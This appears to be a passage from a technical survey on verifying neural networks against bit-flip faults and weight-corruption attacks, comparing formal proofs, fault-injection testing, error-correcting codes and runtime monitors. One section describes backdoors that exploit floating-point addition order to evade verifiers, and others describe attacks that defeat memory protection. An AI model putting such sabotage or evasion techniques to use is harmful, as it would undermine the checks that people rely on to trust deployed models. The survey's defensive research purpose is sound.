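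These counts suggest that proofs for two or three faults might be feasible for small networks. The classifier with 8,280 parameters has fewer pairs of parameters than an image has sets of three pixels, and it has more triples than there are sets of four pixels but fewer than there are sets of five. A network with 109,700 parameters has 6 billion pairs, fewer than the sets of four pixels, and 220 trillion triples, nearly as many as the sets of six. The comparison understates the difficulty, because weights can change in any layer and a sign flip can be much larger than any change to a pixel. So far, all these verifiers have handled only changed pixels.

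For weights, requiring one particular parameter to be faulty looks especially promising because a single proof could then cover every pair that includes it. All pairs would then need only 8,280 successful proofs. The verifier could also divide the cases by layer. Two faults can be distributed across four layers of parameters in only ten ways, four of which put both faults in the same layer. For a single image, a few-pixel verifier could handle those four cases directly.

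### Formulas for the number of failures

An older line of work avoids both search and bound propagation. *When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) treats a network as a distributed system whose neurons and connections can fail independently. A failed neuron may output zero ("crash") or send an arbitrary value. The network approximates a function with values between 0 and 1. Its output is within ε′ of the function without faults and must stay within a larger distance ε when faults occur, so faults may move the output by at most ε − ε′.

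A network with one hidden layer tolerates up to (ε − ε′)/w crashed neurons, where ε − ε′ is the largest change in the output that the faults are allowed to cause and w is the size of the largest output weight. If w is 0.001 and the output may change by up to 0.05, the network tolerates 50 crashes. This guarantee holds for every input and every choice of 50 neurons, and computing the bound takes one division.

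With L hidden layers, the error from a faulty neuron can grow on its way to the output. Let layer l have N_l neurons, f_l of them faulty, and let w_l be its largest incoming weight. Let λ be the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid, and C the largest value that a faulty neuron can send. The output then changes by at most

C × w_(L+1) × Σ f_l × g_(l+1) × … × g_L, with g_m = λ × (N_m − f_m) × w_m,

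where the sum runs over the hidden layers and w_(L+1) is the largest output weight. The network tolerates the faults if this is less than ε − ε′.

A faulty connection into layer l counts λ × w_l times as much as a faulty neuron in that layer. For corrupted weights, the formula needs two corrections. The factor w_l should be the distance the fault moves the weight, which for a sign flip is slightly more than the layer's largest weight. The factor N_m − f_m should be N_m, because a neuron with one faulty connection still passes on errors that arrive through its other connections.

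Suppose a network has three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid neurons and its largest weight is 0.5 in every layer. A fault changes one weight in the first layer by 0.5. The second and third layers each multiply the error by 0.25 × 100 × 0.5 = 12.5, so the bound on the change in the output is

0.25 × 0.5 × 12.5 × 12.5 × 0.5 ≈ 9.8.

The function's range is only 1, so the formula cannot certify even this one fault. The formula assumes that every weight is as large as the largest one and that all the errors add up. If the weights have a typical size of 0.05 and random signs, most of the errors cancel, and a layer would multiply the error by roughly 0.25 × √100 × 0.05, or about 0.13, instead of 12.5. Tsai and colleagues' formula is tighter because it adds up the actual sizes of a neuron's weights, but it also ignores cancellation.

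El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bound tight, which is true in the sense that some networks reach it. In a later paper, *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (2019), they and their colleagues call such worst-case bounds pessimistic, because they usually grow exponentially with depth.

The bound also needs a finite C. If a faulty neuron can send values of any size, no network can tolerate even one such neuron. Sigmoid neurons never output more than 1, but ReLU neurons have no such limit, so a verifier would first have to bound their outputs under faults.

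For chance failures, El-Mhamdi and colleagues replace the worst case with a probability. They call a network fault tolerant if the probability that faults increase its error by ε or more is at most δ. They show that even estimating the average error from random crashes is NP-hard in general, so they restrict the problem to wide layers in which neighbouring neurons compute similar functions and each neuron rarely fails. The average error is then approximately the failure probability times the sum of the output's sensitivities to each neuron, and its variance falls in proportion to the width of the layer. For example, if a network averages n equal inputs and each fails with probability p, the variance of the error is about p/n, compared with about p for a network that relies on one input. The approximation requires smooth activation functions and can fail for ReLU networks, and it does not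 apply when an attacker chooses which neurons fail.

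## What a proof leaves uncovered, and how it combines with memory protection

A proof of k-fault tolerance applies to a deployed network only if every input lies in the verified region, at most k parameters are corrupt at the same time, all the corruption is in stored parameters, and the machine computes the function that the verifier analysed.

### Inputs and fault budgets

Each of Zhang and colleagues' proofs for digit classifiers covers one image and small variations of it. In use, the classifier receives new images that no proof covers. Covering every 28 × 28 image with regions nine grey levels wide would take more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ regions. Most of those images are noise, but nobody can state precisely which ones show digits. The problem is smaller for ACAS Xu, where one property covers a range of positions and speeds.

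The budget k counts every parameter that is corrupt at a given time, including those corrupted long ago. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a program typically loads its weights into main memory only once. A corrupted weight therefore affects every later input, and faults accumulate until the system reloads the weights from a clean copy.

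Suppose random flips hit a network's weights once per 1,000 hours on average. Without reloading, the chance of two or more flips within 1,000 hours is about 26%. If the system reloads the weights every 10 hours, the chance that two or more flips fall into the same interval during those 1,000 hours drops to about 0.5%. Frequent reloading therefore makes a proof for k = 1 much more useful against chance errors. It helps less against an attacker, who may flip several bits in quick succession.

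### Faults outside the stored parameters

Memory also holds activations, the values that neurons produce during a run, and a proof about stored parameters does not cover faults in them. Geissler and colleagues flipped single sign or exponent bits in ResNet-50, an image classifier that used 32-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping a bit in a weight made a correct classification wrong in 1.8% of cases, and flipping one in an activation did so in 1.3%. Activation faults are shorter-lived than weight faults because the next input overwrites them.

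Bound propagation could cover one faulty activation by giving that neuron a wide interval. But BFAVerifier assumes the machine converts the stored integers back to floating-point numbers before computing, so the activations are floating-point too. A flipped exponent bit can multiply such a value by up to 2¹²⁸, and few networks would pass verification with an interval that wide.

Bit-flip attacks now also target the compiled code of neural networks, as Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) note in *From Arithmetic to Logic*. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuit the user sets through configuration memory, a flip in that memory can change the circuit itself. Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks*, flipped configuration bits on an FPGA that ran a digit classifier with 1-bit weights. About 0.2% of the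 flips caused a misclassification and 1.2% crashed the system.

### Arithmetic on the deployed machine

Verifiers usually prove a property of the network as a function on real numbers. A computer rounds after each operation, so its result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit floating point, both give 1. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the machine processes at once.

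Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this. They added neurons that compute sums of this kind to a digit classifier with 98.11% accuracy. An unexpected result activates a backdoor that changes nearly every answer. One network kept its accuracy when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, but its accuracy fell to 0.11% when the same processor handled one at a time.

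Szász and colleagues tested verifiers in ten configurations on three backdoors that depend on the order of additions. All ten detected the easiest, four detected the intermediate one, and none detected the hardest. The network with the hardest backdoor adds 512 ones, then adds 2⁵³ and subtracts it again, in 64-bit arithmetic. In that order the result is 512. If the network instead adds 2⁵³ first and subtracts it last, rounding removes each added 1 and the result is 0, which activates the backdoor. This backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments tested, but a verifier that covers every possible order should still have found it. All ten configurations also missed a backdoor that reacts to a different precision from the verifier's.

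These networks are sabotaged deliberately. In an ordinary network, rounding errors are tiny and matter only when two outputs are almost equal. The attack is mainly a concern when a buyer relies on verification to check a supplier's network. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for the deployed network if the machine always adds in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the machine.

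Quantisation makes this sabotage harder. In a layer of 8-bit weights, the largest weight is at most 128 times the smallest nonzero one, so a saboteur cannot give one neuron the weights 2²⁴ and 1. They would have to build up the large value over several layers. In a floating-point network, one accidental flip of an exponent bit can create the same mix of sizes. Chips that compute only with integers avoid the ordering problem, because integer sums are exact in any order unless they overflow. But these chips also round the activations, which BFAVerifier does not model.

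### The gap in size

In its main experiments, BFAVerifier checked every parameter of networks with up to 129,900 parameters, and one 14-hour task covered 1.2 million. Attackers have broken ResNet-18, which has 11.2 million parameters, and QwQ-32B, which is about 250,000 times the size of the 129,900-parameter network. Checking Llama-3.1-8B on one input would take more than four years on one graphics processor at the speed SymPoly reached on the 100-neuron networks, and SymPoly would run far slower on so large a model. Zhang and colleagues also give no rules for the attention layers in language models.

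### Fault-injection testing

Testers can flip bits in a network of any size and count how often the output goes wrong, which gives a statistical estimate of the failure rate. If they do this on the real machine, the test includes its actual arithmetic, code and activations.

Souvatzoglou and colleagues flipped a random 194,031 of the 1,940,316 configuration bits likely to affect the circuit. They state a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points at 99% confidence, which assumes that half of all flips do harm, the rate at which sampling error is largest. For the measured rate of 0.2%, the margin is only about 0.025 points, so the chip has roughly 3,900 bits that cause misclassification, give or take 500. A smaller sample of about 16,000 flips gave similar results.

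The sample covered a tenth of the bits, so the positions of about 3,500 harmful ones remain unknown. Even if a test of 194,031 random flips in the weights of an 8-bit ResNet-18 found none harmful, up to about 1,400 of its 90 million weight bits could still be harmful, at 95% confidence.

Testing every possible case amounts to a proof. Souvatzoglou and colleagues did this for the chip's 6,462 flip-flops, which each hold one bit during a computation. They simulated a flip in each flip-flop at each of the 235 clock cycles of a classification, about 1.5 million faults in total. The result is exact for that classification but could differ for another image.

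### Error-correcting codes and checksums

Memory protection works on the stored bits, regardless of what the network computes. If it restores every weight, the network gives its original answer on every input, including inputs that no verifier has covered.

A common error-correcting code for main memory adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit word. It corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. Three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere in the word, in which case the decoder changes a fourth bit and reports a successful correction. Geissler and colleagues add that many devices protect only selected blocks of memory because of the cost.

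Error correction also changes which proofs are useful. BFAVerifier's default fault model includes a single flip in one parameter, which this code already repairs. The dangerous faults are three or more flips in one word, which holds eight 8-bit weights. With the check bits, a word has 72 bits and 59,640 possible triple flips. The smallest digit classifier has 8,280 parameters, which fill 1,035 words, so there are about 62 million ways to flip three bits in the same word. A computer could test all of them for a single image. By comparison, there are 48 trillion ways to flip one bit in each of three parameters.

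A checksum detects errors but doesn't correct them. The simplest kind adds up a block of weights and compares the total with a stored value. It catches any single flip, but if an attacker clears a bit in one weight and sets the same bit in another, the total stays the same. A cryptographic hash catches such changes in practice, but it requires the machine to reread all the weights for every check, and a fault can do harm until the next check.

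*SANAI*, from November 2026, describes a much stronger code that needs no extra memory. In the version for language models, the encoder takes the top four bits of each of 12 weights (48 bits) and computes 88 check bits that can correct up to 12 errors. It stores these check bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers. An attack on sign bits flips at most one bit per weight, so it causes at most 12 errors in each group. If the check bits are intact, the code therefore reverses every sign-bit attack on the protected layers. Like a proof of tolerance, this is a worst-case guarantee, but it holds however many weights the attack hits, with no budget k.

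The results for random errors vary more than the paper's summary suggests. It reports accuracy within about one percentage point of normal with up to 12% of bits flipped, but several models lost more:

| Model and test | No errors | 6% of bits flipped | 12% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |
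| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 68.5% | 57.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 77.9% | 51.9% | – |

The two language models did worse partly because some of their check bits were stored in the layers under attack. The main image tests kept the check bits free of errors. When errors also affected the layers that store the check bits, ResNet-18's accuracy at 12% fell to 89.3%.

An attacker who knows the layout can exceed the limit of 12 errors by flipping two bits in the same weight. On the language model Qwen2-0.5B, this attack needed about 600 flips to do the damage that 26 flips did without protection. Secretly rearranging the weights blocked the attack in tests with up to 1,300 errors, as long as the attacker did not have the key. *SANAI* also describes a simpler hardware checker that only raises an alarm. A version that corrected errors itself would silently produce wrong values in 44 to 47% of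 blocks with more errors than it can handle.

The hidden check bits alter the stored weights slightly, so a verifier should analyse the network after encoding.

### Watching the network while it runs

*BARE-AI*, from October 2026, proposes detecting faults by their effect on activations. Counters on the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of values near zero, and a small classifier labels them normal or abnormal. Detection accuracy reached 98% on image models and ranged from 74% to 95% on language models. The hardware adds less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to running time, regardless of how many bits an attacker flips. However, the accuracy figures come from a larger classifier running in software, not the 28-neuron network used for the overhead figures.

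After an alarm, the system resets any weight that lies unusually far from its layer's average. This repair works best on the huge values that exponent flips create. It would probably miss a sign flip that turns an 8-bit weight from 85 into −43, because −43 is not an unusual value.

Simple range checks have the same weakness. They raise an alarm when an activation exceeds the largest value seen in normal use. Geissler and colleagues found that these checks caught over 99% of the single weight faults that caused a misclassification in floating-point networks. But *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) found that none of the harmful faults in an 8-bit network pushed the largest activation beyond its normal range.

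DeepDyve compares each answer with that of a much smaller network and repeats the calculation if they differ. It removed up to 90% of the risk, weighted by how serious each error was, for about 10% more computation. But it accepts the second answer unconditionally, on the assumption that the fault has disappeared by then, and a corrupted weight in main memory would still be there.

### Networks that are less sensitive to faults

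Design and training can reduce the average damage of a flip. Bacellar and colleagues calculated a neuron's expected squared error when each stored bit flips independently with probability p. For small p and B-bit integer weights, it is approximately

p × (4^B − 1)/3 × (sum of the squared inputs).

The middle factor is 21,845 for 8 bits and 85 for 4 bits, but these numbers are in squared integer steps, and a 4-bit step is about 18 times as large as an 8-bit step if the largest weight is the same. In Zhang and colleagues' quantisation scheme, with a largest weight of 1, the factor becomes 1.35 for 8 bits and 1.73 for 4 bits. The large reduction in error comes from abandoning floating point, and going from 8 bits to 4 does not reduce this error further.

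Bacellar and colleagues favour networks that replace weights with lookup tables. Each neuron reads K bits and uses them as an address in a table of 2^K stored bits. With K = 6, a flipped bit affects the neuron's output for only one of 64 input patterns and can only change it between 0 and 1. The output of each neuron in the last layer counts as a vote for a class, and the class with the most votes wins. A fault in that layer changes at most one vote, so a class that leads by more than k votes still wins after any k faults there. Faults in earlier layers can change several votes. The vote count is also the same in any order, which removes the problem that Szász and colleagues exploited.

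On benchmarks for small devices, lookup-table networks stayed accurate at error rates where floating-point networks lost accuracy sharply. The theory covers only independent random bit flips, so it gives no guarantee against bursts of flips or flips in bits an attacker chooses. Bacellar and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that lookup tables alone can replace large image networks or transformers.

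### Protecting only the parameters that the verifier cannot clear

Zhang and colleagues propose combining verification with memory protection. BFAVerifier lists the parameters that it cannot prove safe, and the operator protects only those. The operator could, for example, keep copies of them in on-chip memory, which, according to *BARE-AI*, Rowhammer cannot corrupt. If the protection works, the network is 1-fault tolerant on the verified region, because a fault in any other parameter is harmless.

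As an example, Zhang and colleagues mention protecting 0.01% of a network's parameters. Many of their measured shares are higher, even for one input region at a time:

| 8-bit networks | Input region and flips | Share not proved safe | Parameters to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers, 8,280 to 52,460 parameters | one image, one flip | up to 0.8% | up to about 70 |
| Digit classifiers with 100 neurons per layer | radius 4, up to four flips | about 0.6% | about 700 |
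| ACAS Xu, about 13,000 parameters | one safety property, up to four flips | 0.1% to 2.0% | 13 to 260 |

The list of parameters that need protection depends on the input. In the small 4-bit network from the earlier sections, four of the 12 parameters have a breaking flip on the input (1, 1): both output biases and both output weights on the second hidden neuron. On the input (−0.2, −0.2), the intact network outputs "class 2", and three parameters have a breaking flip: both output biases and the bias of the first hidden neuron. An operator who protected only the first list would leave that hidden bias exposed. Covering both inputs requires protecting five parameters.

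If each image's list contains 0.1% of the parameters, the merged list for 1,000 images could contain anywhere from 0.1% of the parameters, if the lists are identical, to all of them, if no two lists overlap. Zhang and colleagues report average shares, not merged lists, but most of their small networks gave the same result on all 20 images, which suggests that the lists overlap considerably. To estimate how often new images would add parameters, an operator could fix the merged list and then test images drawn at random. If 100 of them add no parameters, then at most about 3% of all such images would add any, at 95% confidence.

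Protecting the merged list guarantees nothing against two faults. In the small network, the pair of sign flips described earlier still changes the answer on (1, 1), and neither weight is on either list. *SANAI* shows the same limit on a larger scale. With 10% of an ImageNet ResNet-18 protected, the code corrected every error in the protected part after a 500-flip attack, but accuracy was only 1.5% because of the damage elsewhere.

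### Is verification worth the effort?

Memory protection has the advantage of not depending on the inputs, and *SANAI* has applied it to models with up to 13 billion parameters. Souvatzoglou and colleagues left the weight memory out of their study partly because error-correcting codes can protect it. The networks that BFAVerifier can check are also small enough to protect completely. An ACAS Xu network takes about 13 kilobytes, and three copies of the 129,900-parameter classifier would fit in 390 kilobytes. Selective protection would save the most memory in large models, but no verifier can yet list what to protect in them.

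Zhang and colleagues argue that no existing defence is guaranteed to remove every risk from bit flips. Bacellar and colleagues point out that small, low-power devices often lack the energy and chip area for strong error correction. Verification requires no hardware changes, and it can show that, for the inputs that matter, a network needs no protection against single faults.

For large models, memory protection is currently more useful than verification. Verification makes more sense for small networks on hardware that the operator cannot change. On machines that already have error correction, proofs about single bit flips add little, and verifiers would be more useful if they covered the multiple flips within a word that error correction fails to correct.
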